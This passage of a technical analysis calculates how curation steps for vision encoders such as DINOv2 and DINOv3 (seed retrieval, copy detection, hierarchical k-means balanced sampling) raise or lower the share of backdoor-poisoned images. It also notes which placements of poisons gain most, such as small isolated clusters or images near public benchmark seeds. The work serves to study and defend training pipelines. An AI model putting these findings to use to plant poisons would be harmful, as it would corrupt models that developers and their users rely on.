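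(1 − 32/100,000)^1300 ≈ 0.66

so 34% would survive. Real seeds do not pick at random. A typical Rottweiler portrait is close to many seeds and an odd one is close to few, so lists overlap more than chance would have it and the true rate is probably below 34%.

The whole pool's survival rate is about 17%. Relative to that, the poisons' enrichment factor is 2.5 with no collisions, 1.2 with half the places lost and 0.3 at k = 4. The 1.2 is too low, because collisions elsewhere would also shrink the corpus. If half the places at every large seed dataset collided, the pool's survival rate would fall to just under 10%, and the poisons' factor would be 2.1.

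The result depends heavily on the number of rivals. This table uses the random-overlap formula and takes 17% as the rate for the pool:

| Comparable images in the pool | Survival, k = 32 | Enrichment factor | Survival, k = 4 | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% | 5.9 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 34% | 2.0 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.03 |

If no two seeds retrieve the same image, a category with 1,300 seeds has 41,600 places at k = 32, and it gains share if the pool has fewer than about 250,000 comparable images, or one in 3,000. An average ImageNet-22k category has about 650 seeds and 2,600 places at k = 4, so it gains share only if the pool has fewer than about 15,000 comparable images. Poisons aimed at an ImageNet-1k category therefore have about 16 times as many places open to them as poisons aimed at a typical ImageNet-22k category.

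In all these cases, the whole category gains or loses together. The poisons are 0.1% of the comparable photographs before retrieval and, on average, 0.1% of those that enter the corpus. Retrieval can make Rottweilers more common in the corpus than in the pool, and indistinguishable poisons become more common with them, but on average the ratio of poisoned to clean Rottweilers stays the same.

An average of 42 poisons survive, and the number would usually fall between about 32 and 52 if they are scattered among the other photographs. If they lie close together, they tend to be retrieved or missed together. Each seed can retrieve only k images, so m seeds can admit at most k × m poisons. If a hundred nearly identical poisons lie within reach of only one seed, at most 32 can get in when k is 32, and at most four when k is 4.

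### When the encoder notices a small difference

The calculation above assumes that the encoder does not separate the poisons from comparable photographs, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. For each seed, retrieval keeps the 32 most similar of 100,000 comparable photographs, the top 0.03%. A small change in an image's similarity to the seed moves it a long way in that ranking.

Suppose that the similarities between a seed and the comparable photographs follow a bell curve, and that the trigger lowers a poison's similarity to every seed by half a standard deviation. The poison's chance of reaching the top 0.03% of any one list then falls to about a seventh of what it was, and the survival rate drops from 34% to 6%. If the trigger raises the similarity by the same amount, the rate climbs to 90%. These exact numbers are unreliable, because real similarities need not follow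 a bell curve and the calculation ignores that a photograph close to one Rottweiler seed is likely to be close to others. But the survival rate is probably still very sensitive to small shifts in similarity, because retrieval keeps such a small fraction of a crowded category.

How far real triggers move an embedding has to be measured by experiment, and Gupta and Passerone's detector gives a hint for one kind of poison. They altered photographs from ten ImageNet categories with projected gradient descent, which changes pixels in many small steps to mislead a classifier. The accuracy of ConvNeXt, the image classifier they attacked, fell from nearly 100% to about 8%. They then computed embeddings of altered and unaltered photographs with ImageBind, an encoder not used in the attack, and trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart. The best, a support vector machine, made no errors on the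 held-out part of a set of 1,000 images, even when trained on only a tenth of them.

So alterations of this type detectably change an encoder's embeddings, but retrieval might still keep the altered images. Retrieval uses only an image's cosine similarity to a seed, and that can stay nearly the same even when a classifier finds a consistent difference along one direction of the embedding. These poisons also carry no trigger. A test would have to run retrieval on them to show whether they keep their places in the ranking.

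### Collisions and images that count more than once

For sample-based retrieval, Oquab and colleagues report counts of exactly k times the number of seeds, as if no two seeds had retrieved the same image, and the table's caption describes these counts as "the actual number of retrieved images".

The corpus may contain several copies of some images, or the engineers may have gone further down each list to replace images already taken. The table may instead give a calculated product that nobody checked against the files.

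If the DINOv2 dataset kept repeats, collisions hardly affect the poisons' average influence. The 100,000 comparable photographs share 41,600 places, so 100 poisons hold about 42 places between them however much the retrieval lists overlap. If half of those places are collisions, 21 poisons get in, with two entries each on average. The encoder then trains on fewer different poisons, but on each one more often. The largest DINOv2 model trained for 625,000 steps of 3,072 images each, or 1.92 billion draws, which is about 13.5 for each of the 142 million entries. An image that five seeds had retrieved would be drawn about 68 times.

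Repeats do affect the ceiling on enrichment. Let r be the average number of corpus entries per poison, counting zero for those that stay out. With N pool images and n entries,

E = r × N/n

Without repeats, r is at most 1 and E at most about 6. With repeats, r exceeds 1 whenever the seeds offer more places than there are comparable images. If the pool had only 20,000 comparable Rottweilers, they would share 41,600 places, so r would be about 2.1 and E about 12, twice the maximum without repeats. In the original example r is 0.42, so this limit does not matter.

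Skipping images that have already been taken would restore the ceiling, but the lists would then include images less similar to their seeds. With 20,000 comparable Rottweilers and 41,600 places, every Rottweiler would get in, poisoned or not, and the other 21,600 places would go to the next nearest images, presumably other dogs. Images only loosely related to a seed would then get in mainly through rare categories. The rule would also give extra places to photographs that served as seeds in both versions of ImageNet, since each would bring in 36 new images, and the survival rate in the example would rise from 42% to 47%.

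The code that might settle which of these happened does not seem to be public. The curation code Meta has released is for the clustering method of Vo and colleagues, which uses no seeds. According to Codesota's *LVD-142M*, a page on a site that catalogues machine-learning benchmarks, users have asked on GitHub for the dataset and its curation code, and Meta has not released the dataset. This secondary source may be out of date. Unless Meta publishes more, it will remain unclear whether DINOv2 trained on repeated web images.

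The later LingBot-Vision paper is clearer. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates after retrieval and then gave every image the same probability of being drawn. If that step also removed extra copies of images that several seeds had retrieved, the ceiling holds for their corpus. Their ceiling is about 14, higher than DINOv2's, because they chose 143 million images from about 2 billion. Siméoni and colleagues do not discuss such repeats in the retrieved part of DINOv3's data.

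### Small seed datasets: flowers and museum objects

For the smaller seed datasets, whether a poisoned image survives depends on cluster-based retrieval's limits of 10,000 images per cluster and one million per dataset. Oquab and colleagues mention only in the appendix that a cluster must contain at least four seeds, while their main text describes sampling from the cluster of every query image.

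Let c be the number of images in a cluster with enough seeds and R the total number of candidates that the dataset brought in. If the engineers drew at random at both steps, an image in that cluster survives with probability

min(1, 10,000/c) × min(1, 1,000,000/R)

The average cluster holds 7,440 images, so in an average cluster the first factor is 1 and only the second matters. It varies enormously:

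| Seed dataset | Clusters used | Candidates R | Survival in an average cluster | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterTime, old photographs | 83 | 830,000 | 100% | 6.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 106 | 1,060,000 | 94% | 5.6 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 139 | 1,390,000 | 72% | 4.3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 275 | 2,750,000 | 36% | 2.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 722 | 7,220,000 | 14% | 0.8 |
| Food-101 | 2,167 | 21,670,000 | 5% | 0.3 |
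| Met (artworks) | 6,286 | 62,860,000 | 1.6% | 0.1 |

A poison in one of the flower clusters is almost sure to be kept, while a poison in one of the Met clusters has about one chance in 63. The difference comes from how many clusters the seeds reach. The flower photographs fill at least four places in only 106 clusters, so the limit of one million removes almost none of the candidates. The artworks reach 6,286 clusters, which must share the same limit. A dataset raises its poisons' share if it brings in fewer than about six million candidates.

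With 7,440 images per cluster instead of the doubtful 10,000, the flowers would have 789,000 candidates and keep them all, while the Met would have 47 million and keep 2.1%. The flowers would still keep a much larger share than the Met. Large clusters would lower both shares. In a flower cluster of 50,000 images, for example, only one image in five reaches the second cut.

Neither step requires a candidate to look like a seed; it only has to fall in the same cluster. K-means assigns every pool image to its nearest centre, however distant, so in a cluster with four flower seeds, an outlier is as likely to be chosen as a clear photo of a tulip. With 100,000 clusters, images in the same cluster are fairly similar in crowded regions, but may be very different in sparse ones.

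The filter excludes every image in the other clusters. The rows of Oquab and colleagues' table add up to 18,300 clusters with enough seeds, or fewer if datasets share some clusters, as the two indoor-scene datasets surely do. At least 82% of the clusters therefore contribute no images by this route, including any with three seeds or fewer.

A web image can also be selected by more than one route. If a photograph of a dog has a 42% chance of selection through its ImageNet category and a 36% chance through a pet cluster, its combined chance is 63%, assuming the two are independent.

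### What outsiders can know

Seed-set retrieval gives little protection against an attacker who wants a model to confuse triggered images with a benchmark category, such as ImageNet's Rottweilers. The seed datasets are public, and photographs of that category are already near the seeds. Retrieval protects best against attackers who poison images without regard to the seeds.

Outsiders can also reproduce the distance measure that some pipelines use. Fu and colleagues computed their embeddings with a DINOv2 model that Meta has released, and they name most of their seeds, so anyone can compute an image's similarity to ImageNet's photographs the same way the pipeline does. This is largely true of DINOv3's balanced part too, though outsiders would have to guess which size of DINOv2 the engineers used.

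Outsiders still cannot work out whether an image would be among the k nearest, because that depends on every other image in the pool. Neither the Instagram pool nor LingBot-Vision's in-house pool is public. DINOv2's pool came from a public web archive, but the downloaded and filtered version has not been released. An outsider would therefore know an image's distance but not its rank, which depends heavily on the size of the pool. In the Rottweiler example, the same photograph has a survival rate of 98% among 10,000 other images and 4% among a million.

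If no image counts twice, the ceiling on the enrichment factor limits how much an attacker could gain by knowing the seeds. Compared with images that resemble the pool as a whole, poisoned images could survive at most about six times as often for DINOv2 and 14 times as often for LingBot-Vision. The relative gain over noise images has no limit, because they have no chance of surviving. Keeping the seeds secret would hide less than it seems to, since an outsider who guessed ImageNet would nearly always be right.

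Defenders have the same information as attackers, and they also have the pool itself. They can count how many comparable images it contains for each seed category to find the categories where retrieval keeps nearly everything. No published pipeline reports these counts.

### Copy detection as a safeguard

One reply to these worries is that DINOv2's pipeline removes close copies of benchmark images before retrieval. It detects them with SSCD, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same original picture, so a new photograph of a Rottweiler is not a copy of an ImageNet Rottweiler, even if the two look much alike.

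Pizzi and colleagues train the network towards that distinction by teaching it to match a picture with altered versions of itself. They also add a loss term that pushes apart the embeddings of different pictures, most strongly when they are close. In a trial on ImageNet, giving this term more weight improved copy detection but lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings.

The alterations used in training include pasted text, emoji, rotation, JPEG compression and, in a small share of cases, rectangles cut from other images. An ImageNet photograph with a coloured square stuck on it should therefore match its original easily. The pipeline would remove nearly all such copies if the appendix is right about the reference images, and keep nearly all of them if the main text is right. By comparison, at most 42% of fresh photographs survived.

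DINOv2's thresholds would remove more than copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open dataset for training image generators, uses the same detector at a cosine similarity of 0.75. Pizzi and colleagues recommend that value because 90% of the pairs above it in their test set are true copies. Mistakes can occur well above 0.75, and two images with the same template but different data and titles scored over 0.9. *GPIC* (2026), which describes another image-generation dataset, sets the threshold at 0.95 to keep distinct but related images, and this removed about 9% of 110 million images. If Oquab and colleagues ran the detector in the same form, their much lower thresholds of 0.6 and 0.45 probably linked many merely similar pictures, and a fresh Rottweiler photograph could have been removed with them.

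Copy detection before retrieval reduces the number of surviving poisons only if it removes them at a higher rate than the honest photographs around them, or if it leaves fewer photographs than there are places. The number of places is fixed, so removing honest photographs gives each remaining poison a better chance of being retrieved. Suppose the detector removes a third of the 100,000 comparable photographs and treats poisoned and honest ones alike. About 67 poisons and 66,600 honest photographs remain. The 41,600 places now cover 62% of them, so about 42 poisons are retrieved, the same number as without copy detection.

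The duplicate detector would remove poisons at a higher rate than honest images if the poisons were versions of one picture, because the first pass keeps a single image from each group. A hundred altered uploads of one photograph would be reduced to one. If the poisons were instead a hundred different photographs with the same small patch, they would probably not form a group, since the network has learned to ignore things pasted onto a picture. The detector could even remove honest images faster, because they include many reposts of popular pictures. If it removed a third of the honest photographs and no poisons, the survival rate of the poisons would rise to 62%.

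## How balanced sampling would change the share of a group of poisons

Balanced sampling takes at most a fixed number of images, the cap, from each cluster, so a poison's chance of reaching the corpus depends mainly on how many other images are in its cluster. The figures below are calculated from the published sampling rules, not measured in an attack.

### Survival under a cap

Suppose a cluster holds s images and the cap is n. The sampler draws min(n, s) of them at random, so each image in the cluster survives with probability

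min(n, s) / s = min(1, n/s)

The sampler keeps every image in a cluster no larger than the cap. If the cluster is twice as large as the cap, each image has a one in two chance of being kept, and if it is a hundred times as large, one in a hundred.

The survival rate cannot exceed 1 unless the sampler draws the same image twice. Vo and colleagues write that they take all the images of a small cluster "without over-sampling", and Huang and colleagues write that they draw from their finest clusters "uniformly at random without replacement". The instructions that Vo and colleagues published with their code do not specify whether the list of image positions the sampler returns can contain repeats, so the evidence that no image is drawn twice is the wording of the two papers. If that reading is right, balanced sampling raises a group's share only by removing other images.

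With N images in the pool and M in the corpus, the enrichment factor of poisons in a cluster of s images is

E = min(1, n/s) × N/M

Poisons in a cluster above the cap gain share (E > 1) when the cluster's size s is smaller than nN/M. If every cluster reaches the cap, M is n times the number of clusters, so nN/M is the average cluster size. Poisons then gain share in clusters smaller than average and lose it in larger ones. If some clusters fall short of the cap, the break-even size is somewhat above the average.

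Hummel and colleagues keep the recordings nearest each cluster centre instead of drawing at random. With this method, min(1, n/s) still gives the fraction of a cluster that is kept, but each item is either certain to be kept or certain to be dropped. Poisons could benefit if they make up most of a cluster and pull its centre towards themselves. If a cluster holds 60 near-identical poisons and 40 clean images and the cap is 50, all 50 places could go to poisons, whereas a random draw would give them about 30.

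### One million images in 110 clusters

A hypothetical pool of one million images has ten clusters of 90,000 images and a hundred clusters of 1,000. To pick 100,000 images, the sampler caps each cluster at 909, because 110 × 909 = 99,990 and a cap of 910 would overshoot the target by 100. Every cluster is larger than the cap, so each supplies 909 images. The ten large clusters shrink from 90% of the pool to 9% of the corpus, and the hundred small ones grow from 10% to 91%.

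| Where the poisons lie | Number in the pool | Share of the pool | Average number selected | Share of the corpus | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fill one small cluster | 1,000 | 0.1% | 909 | 0.91% | 9.1 |
| Scattered through one large cluster | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Spread over all clusters in proportion to their size | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% | 1 |
| They fill one large cluster | 90,000 | 9% | 909 | 0.91% | 0.1 |

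The same 1,000 poisons would make up 0.91% or 0.01% of the balanced sample, depending only on where they lie. If they are scattered through a large cluster, ten would be sampled on average, and the number would usually fall between 4 and 16.

An attacker who fills a cluster with 90,000 poisoned images gets 909 of them into the corpus, the same number as an attacker who fills one with 1,000. Random selection would have kept 9,000 of the 90,000, so the per-cluster cap works as a defence against many poisons concentrated in one cluster.

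Poisons gain just as much when they are in a small cluster with honest images. If 200 poisons lie among 800 honest images, about 182 of them survive, and their share rises from 0.02% to 0.18%. The factor is again 9.1, because it depends on the size of the cluster and not on how many of its images are poisons. The factor is slightly larger for a group smaller than the cap. If 100 poisons form an additional cluster of their own, the cap drops to 908, all 100 survive, and their share rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%.

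Balanced sampling can also change the proportion of poisoned images within the target category. Seed-set retrieval leaves that proportion unchanged on average if the curation encoder cannot tell poisoned and clean images apart. Suppose one of the large clusters holds 90,000 ordinary Rottweiler photographs, and 1,000 Rottweiler photographs with a coloured square form one of the small clusters because the square moves their embeddings. One in 91 Rottweiler photographs in the pool has the square. Balanced sampling puts 909 of each kind in the corpus, so half of the Rottweiler photographs there have the square, the same proportion that Saha and colleagues used in their experiment.

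Real pipelines have far more clusters, and 90,000 Rottweilers would fill many of them. DINOv3's balanced sampling keeps about one image in ten. If it kept ordinary Rottweilers at that average rate, about 9,000 would remain. If it also kept all 1,000 poisons, about one Rottweiler in ten would have the square.

### How neighbouring clusters change the budget

Vo and colleagues sample level by level, dividing each cluster's budget among its child clusters, so a cluster's quota depends on how many siblings it has and how large they are.

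The 110 clusters can serve as the lower level of a two-level hierarchy. The table compares three ways of arranging them, each with 1,000 poisons filling one small cluster. The last column shows flat sampling, which applies the cap only at the top level.

| Arrangement | Poisons selected, level by level | Share of the corpus | Poisons selected, flat sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten top-level clusters, each with one large cluster and ten small ones | 909 | 0.91% | 100 |
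| Eleven top-level clusters: each large cluster alone, all small ones together | 91 | 0.09% | 91 |
| Eleven top-level clusters: the poisons alone, everything else in the other ten | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 |

In the first arrangement, each top-level cluster gets 10,000 places and divides them among eleven children, so the poisons get 909 as before. In the second, each of the eleven top-level clusters gets about 9,091 places. One of them divides its places among the hundred small clusters, which leaves 91 for the poisons and lowers their enrichment factor to 0.9. In the third, the top-level cap is 9,900, and the poisons' cluster is far enough below it that the sampler keeps all 1,000 poisons.

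The poisons' own cluster is the same size in all three cases, so size alone does not determine how their share changes. A small cluster gains share if it has few siblings (clusters with the same parent) or if its siblings are much larger. It gains nothing if it has many small siblings, as might happen to a cluster of images of one unusual dog breed among clusters of other unusual breeds.

### What DINOv3's cluster counts imply

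Siméoni and colleagues selected 1,689 million images from about 17 billion, using five levels of clusters. Dividing both totals by the number of clusters at each level gives these averages:

| Level | Clusters | Average images per cluster | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 200 million | 85 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 million | 2,100 | 210 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 170,000 | 17,000 |
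| 5 (coarsest) | 25,000 | 680,000 | 68,000 |

If every cluster were average, the last column would also give the size of the largest group that the sampler keeps whole, and the column before it would give the size at which a group's share stays the same. A hundred poisons that fill one finest cluster, whose sibling clusters are ordinary, would supply about eight images to the corpus, for an enrichment factor of about 0.85. If they were isolated enough to form a level-2 cluster, the sampler would keep all hundred.

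In this part of the corpus, the enrichment factor reaches its maximum of about 10 only if sampling keeps every poison. The maximum is 7.4 in the main run of Vo and colleagues, who chose 100 million images from 743 million.

Balanced sampling also limits a single group's share of the whole training set. On average, one top-level cluster of DINOv3 supplies one in 25,000 of the balanced images, or 0.004%. The cap could be higher if many top-level clusters are small, but a group confined to one cluster would still hold far less than the 0.5% of the training set that Saha and colleagues poisoned. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because their experiment used 100 categories. A larger share would require poisons in many top-level clusters, each with its own cap.

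### When poisons get their own cluster

Balanced sampling increases the share of a group of poisons most when the group has a small cluster to itself, so the outcome depends on whether the clustering separates a few unusual images from the rest. If m poisons lie at distance δ from a centre that they share with many clean images, giving the poisons their own centre reduces the sum of squared distances by roughly mδ². K-means tends to place a centre there if it would reduce the sum by less elsewhere.

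In Vo and colleagues' example on a line, a crowd of 5,000 points takes two of the three centres, while two points at 2 and two at 3 share the third. Whether the small groups get separate centres depends on their size and the distance between them. With m points in each group, sharing a centre at 2.5 gives a total squared distance of 2m × 0.25 = m/2, and a second centre for the crowd reduces the crowd's total by 12.5. Each small group therefore gets its own centre once it has more than 25 points. If the groups were 0.1 apart instead of 1, each would need more than 2,500.

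Vo and colleagues considered replacing the squared distance with a higher power. In their simulation this spread the centres more evenly, because a higher power gives more weight to distant points and less to the number of points near a centre. They set the idea aside because finding the centres would take too much computation with hundreds of millions of images. In the example on the line, if the fourth power replaced the square, a single point at 2 and a single point at 3 would already get separate centres. So methods that treat rare subjects more fairly also give a cluster to a smaller group of poisons.

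K-means does not always find the best clustering, so the starting centres matter too. If DINOv3's 200 million finest clusters had started from images picked at random, each image would have had a one in 85 chance of being picked. A group of eight poisons would have had a 9% chance of containing a starting centre, and a group of 85 a 63% chance. K-means++, which Vo and colleagues use, chooses each new starting centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest one already chosen. Compared with random picking, this raises the chance for an isolated group and lowers it for a group in a dense region.

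Poisons made from different photographs are less likely to form one group. If the trigger moves every embedding a little in the same direction, each poison still lies close to clean photographs with the same pose and background. The finest clusters, with 85 images on average, will separate a Rottweiler on a beach from one on a sofa before they separate dogs with a square from dogs without one. The poisons are then scattered among clusters of mostly clean images, and balanced sampling keeps them at the same rate as ordinary Rottweilers. They form their own region only if the trigger moves their embeddings farther than the usual distance between photographs of the same breed.

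### Crowded regions and the effect of resampling

For the pool as a whole, Zador's result gives the typical cluster size in crowded and sparse regions. Dividing the density of images, p, by the density of centres, p^(d/(d+2)), gives the number of images per cluster, which is proportional to

p^(2/(d+2))

With d = 1,024, the length of the embeddings in Vo and colleagues' pipeline, clusters in a region 1,000 times as dense as another are only 1.4% larger. An image in the sparse region then survives almost as rarely as one in the crowd, and taking equally many images from each cluster barely changes anyone's share. Each further run of k-means on the centres makes the sizes more unequal:

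| Dimensions in which the embeddings really vary | Ratio of cluster sizes after one run | After 31 runs, as in the four-level hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | about 980 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 1.01 | 1.5 |

If all the clusters are above the cap, the ratio is also how many times more likely an image in the sparse region is to survive than one in the dense region. Because the ratio ranges from 1.5 to nearly 1,000, the formula is of little use for a real pool until someone estimates the effective dimension. Vo and colleagues show almost evenly spread clusters in a simulation of 9,000 points in a plane, which is a much easier case than web images because d is 2 and a single run already takes the square root of the density.

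The example in the instructions for Vo and colleagues' code also uses points in a plane, including a rare group. It has 29,700 random points in five overlapping rings of equal area, with 20,000 points in the most crowded ring and 200 in the sparsest. The sampler picks 1,000 points. If a single run of k-means made the 300 clusters, Zador's formula would give the sparsest ring about 14 of them. The ring would then supply about 47 of the sampled points, an enrichment factor of 7. If the clusters were spread perfectly evenly, the ring would get 60 of them and keep nearly all its 200 points, for a factor close to 30. The actual two-level procedure should fall between these two cases.

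In these calculations, rarity raises the survival rate, but tightness alone does not. A tight group occupies almost no space, so an even clustering would give it at most one cluster, however many images it contains. If the group is larger than the cap, the sampler thins it. The same number of poisons spread over an empty part of the space could occupy several small clusters, and the sampler might keep all of them whole. A tight group gains share only if it is also small and far enough from the clean images.

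Above the finest level, the number of poisons no longer matters directly. The second run of k-means clusters the centres from the first run without weighting them, so a cluster of eight poisons and a cluster of 800 dogs each count as one point. Whether the poisons' centre joins the dogs at the next level depends on its distance from the other centres.

Resampling makes it less likely that a single odd centre gets a higher-level cluster of its own. In the method of Vo and colleagues, each resampling round uses only the members closest to each cluster's centre. It uses half as many as an average cluster contains, or about ten at level 2. If the poisons' centre lies at the edge of a cluster of 40 dog centres, it is unlikely to be among those ten, so it probably won't affect where the new centres go. The algorithm then assigns it to the nearest new centre, and the poisons share a budget with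 dogs.

Each round of resampling keeps every member of a cluster with ten or fewer, but drops most members of crowded clusters. It therefore gives more weight to groups that are already isolated at that level. Vo and colleagues resample only the upper three levels, so resampling does not affect which images share a cluster at the finest level.

Huang and colleagues resample the finest level, and their settings make a separate cluster of poisons much less likely. To save computation, they fit the 20,000 finest centres to a random 5 million of their 64 million images, or about 8%. That sample would include about eight of a hundred poisons and would average 250 images per cluster. Each of the ten resampling rounds keeps the 15 images closest to each centre, so eight poisons at the edge of a cluster would almost never be included. The poisons would end up in a mixed cluster. An average cluster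 keeps about 2,000 of its 3,200 images, the same rate as for the whole pool.

### Copy removal before clustering

Copy removal may shrink a group of poisons before the clustering starts. Vo and colleagues used copy detection to cut their pool from 1.2 billion images to 743 million, and this step would probably have reduced a hundred altered copies of one picture to a single image. Even if balanced sampling kept that image, the group's enrichment factor over the whole pipeline would be 0.12, because only 1% of the poisons would remain, compared with 8.3% of all the original images. For an image without near-copies, the highest possible enrichment factor is 12 over the whole pipeline, compared with 7.4 for balanced sampling alone, because copy removal also discards other images.

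Copy detection would probably not shrink a group of a hundred different photographs with the same small patch, but Huang and colleagues' pruning step could. If all hundred poisons were in one cluster and every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.85, at most one would remain. The group's enrichment factor, relative to the 79 million images before pruning, would then be at most 0.02. If the poisons were less alike than that, they would all remain, while pruning would remove some of the more repetitive clean images around them. Their enrichment factor could then rise to about 2, since 40 million of the 79 million images reached the corpus.

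If the DINOv3 pipeline had no copy detection, the cap may have been its only check on repeated images. Splitting a hundred nearly identical posts between several centres would barely reduce the k-means error, so they would share one of the finest clusters. In an average part of the hierarchy, the sampler would take about eight images from that cluster, so the cap would remove most of the copies, though copy detection would remove more. In a sparse part of the pool, where the cluster has few siblings, the sampler could keep all hundred posts.

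### A corpus mixed from several sources

Balanced sampling supplies only part of what DINOv3 trains on, alongside retrieved images and public datasets. What matters for training is how often the encoder sees poisons, so each source counts by its share of the draws. If a fraction b of the draws comes from the balanced part and a fraction r from the retrieved part, and the public datasets contain no poisons, the enrichment factor over the whole of training is

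E = b × E_b + r × E_r

where E_b and E_r are the factors within the two parts. One draw in ten comes from ImageNet-1k, so b is at most 0.9. For poisons that get in only through balanced sampling, the ceiling therefore drops from 10 to 9, and the other sources lower it further.

Retrieved images can raise or lower the factor. Siméoni and colleagues do not publish the remaining ratios or the size of the retrieved part, so the next table uses invented values. It assumes that 60% of the draws come from the balanced part, 20% from the retrieved part and 20% from public datasets, including ImageNet-1k. It also assumes that the retrieved part has 125 million images, as in DINOv2, so E_r can be at most 17 billion / 125 million = 136.

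| Poisons | E_b | E_r | E over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small isolated group, far from every seed | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Scattered through average clusters, far from every seed | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hidden among common photographs of a seed category | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Small isolated group that the seeds retrieve in full | 10 | 136 | 33 |

For the first two groups, the other sources dilute the poisons. The calculation for the third group uses the factor of 0.1 from the large clusters in the 110-cluster example and the 2.5 found earlier for Rottweilers without collisions. Balanced sampling removes most of the third group's poisons, but retrieval brings some back, and their share falls by less than half over all of training.

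The last row exceeds the ceiling of 10 because training draws retrieved images more often than balanced ones. Under the assumed ratios, the million training steps of 4,096 images would draw each balanced image about 1.5 times and each retrieved image about 6.6 times. A poison in both parts would be drawn about eight times, compared with 0.24 times if training drew evenly from the whole pool. This case is extreme, because it requires seed images with very few similar images in a pool of 17 billion, but it shows that the ceiling of about 10 applies only to the balanced part of DINOv3's data. Calculating the ceiling for training as a whole would require the size of the retrieved part and the ratios at which the engineers mixed the sources.

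## What curation does to rare and common images in clean data

Under the published rules, balanced sampling should raise the share of small, isolated groups of images and cut the share of crowded ones, while seed-set retrieval should favour subjects near the seeds. Engineers can test both predictions on ordinary images. They have sometimes counted which images the sampler kept, but more often they have trained an encoder on the selected images and tested it on rare subjects. That evidence is indirect, because the encoder's score can rise for other reasons.

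### How evenly the clusters spread

Vo and colleagues first simulated 9,000 points on a square, drawn from three dense blobs and a thin, uniform background, and grouped the points into 300 clusters. They then estimated the density of the cluster centres and computed its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the square.

Ordinary k-means put far more centres in the blobs than elsewhere. Adding levels and resampling reduced the divergence from an even spread. With three levels and resampling, it came close to the value for 300 points placed at random on the square, which was used as the lower bound. Two other standard clustering methods, DBSCAN and agglomerative clustering, did not produce an even spread. The method therefore matches the theory in two dimensions, and an isolated group in the sparse background would get more centres than its size warrants.

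To test this on real images, Vo and colleagues matched each of 10,000 clusters of their web pool to an ImageNet category. With ordinary k-means, clusters were about the same size in all categories, and common categories had more of them. With more levels of k-means, common categories had fewer, larger clusters, so a cap on each cluster would remove more of their images. The results appear as scatter plots without a summary number, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was.

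### Which images the sampler kept

Vo and colleagues also report that nine of the 50 largest clusters in their pool showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. Together these clusters held more than 35 million images, about 5% of the pool. Balanced sampling kept around 600,000 of them, which made up 0.6% of the corpus. This gives a measured enrichment factor of about 0.13, close to the 0.1 calculated for a large cluster in the earlier 110-cluster example.

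The count also allows a guess at the cap, which Vo and colleagues do not report. If the nine clusters belong to the top level, each supplied about 67,000 images, which suggests a cap of that size. At most 1,500 of the 10,000 top-level clusters could then have reached the cap, because the corpus has only 100 million images. The sampler would have taken the other 85% or more whole. Those clusters hold at most 100 million images in total, or 13% of the pool. A poisoned image in one of them would be certain to survive, with the maximum enrichment factor of 7.4, but most of the pool lies in clusters that the sampler takes only in part.

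Cutting the share of room images eightfold only slightly weakened what the encoder learned about rooms. Compared with training on the whole pool, its score for labelling pixels in everyday scenes fell from 0.500 to 0.489, and its error in estimating indoor depth rose from 0.312 to 0.335. This is some reason to doubt that thinning a large group of poisoned images would remove their effect, although a subject with 600,000 remaining images is hardly comparable to a planted trigger.

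Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, applied the same method to about 350 million small tiles cut from microscope slides of human tissue. Two dense regions of the embedding space held about two-thirds of the tiles. The researchers built one hierarchy with 62 top-level clusters and another with 2,048, and measured the imbalance of each sample by the total variation distance

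½ Σ_i |p_i − 1/k|

where p_i is the share of cluster i in the sample and k is the number of clusters. The distance is 0 when all clusters have equal shares.

Every sample larger than 1% of the tiles stayed clearly unbalanced because the smallest top-level clusters ran out of tiles. In the hierarchy with 62 top-level clusters, the average cluster holds 5.6 million tiles. An equal split of a 1% sample gives each cluster about 56,000 tiles, so the smallest clusters must hold roughly that many. A 10% sample would include every tile from such a cluster, giving it an enrichment factor of 10, the maximum. So in real data, some groups are small enough for the sampler to take whole, as the calculation for small groups of poisons assumes.

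Chen and colleagues also found that sampling evenly across the top-level clusters left the shares at the level below almost as unequal as they could be, and vice versa. This is the sibling effect calculated earlier, observed in real data, where dense top-level clusters have many children sharing one quota.

The tissue types show how much depends on the grouping. Chen and colleagues compared their 10% sample with one that balanced 266 classes taken from the slides' labels:

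| Tissue | Share of all tiles | Share after cluster balancing | Enrichment factor | Share after label balancing | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0.5 | 6.1% | 1.2 |
| Colon | 5.1% | 3.9% | 0.8 | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| Lung | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.6 | 9.3% | 1.4 |

Lung tissue's share fell under one grouping and rose under the other. Whether poisoned images gain share likewise depends on whether the clustering puts them in their own group, and their number in the pool does not determine that.

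### Training batches that repeat small clusters

Chen and colleagues' balanced sample alone did not improve the encoder. Average accuracy over eight tile-classification tasks was 79.8% with the 10% sample and 79.9% with all the tiles. It rose to 82.0% when they also filled every training batch with equal numbers of tiles from each top-level cluster.

Batches of this kind can exceed the limit that the sample's size sets on the enrichment factor, because they repeat the images of small clusters. Training took 170,000 steps of 2,048 tiles, or 348 million draws, about one for every tile in the pool. Each of the 62 clusters got 5.6 million of these draws. In a cluster of 56,000 tiles, each tile would be drawn about 100 times, so poisons there would have an enrichment factor of about 100 over all of training, ten times the limit. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the slides come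 from two curated medical collections that outsiders cannot easily add to. But engineers who train on web images could build batches the same way to get the same gain in accuracy.

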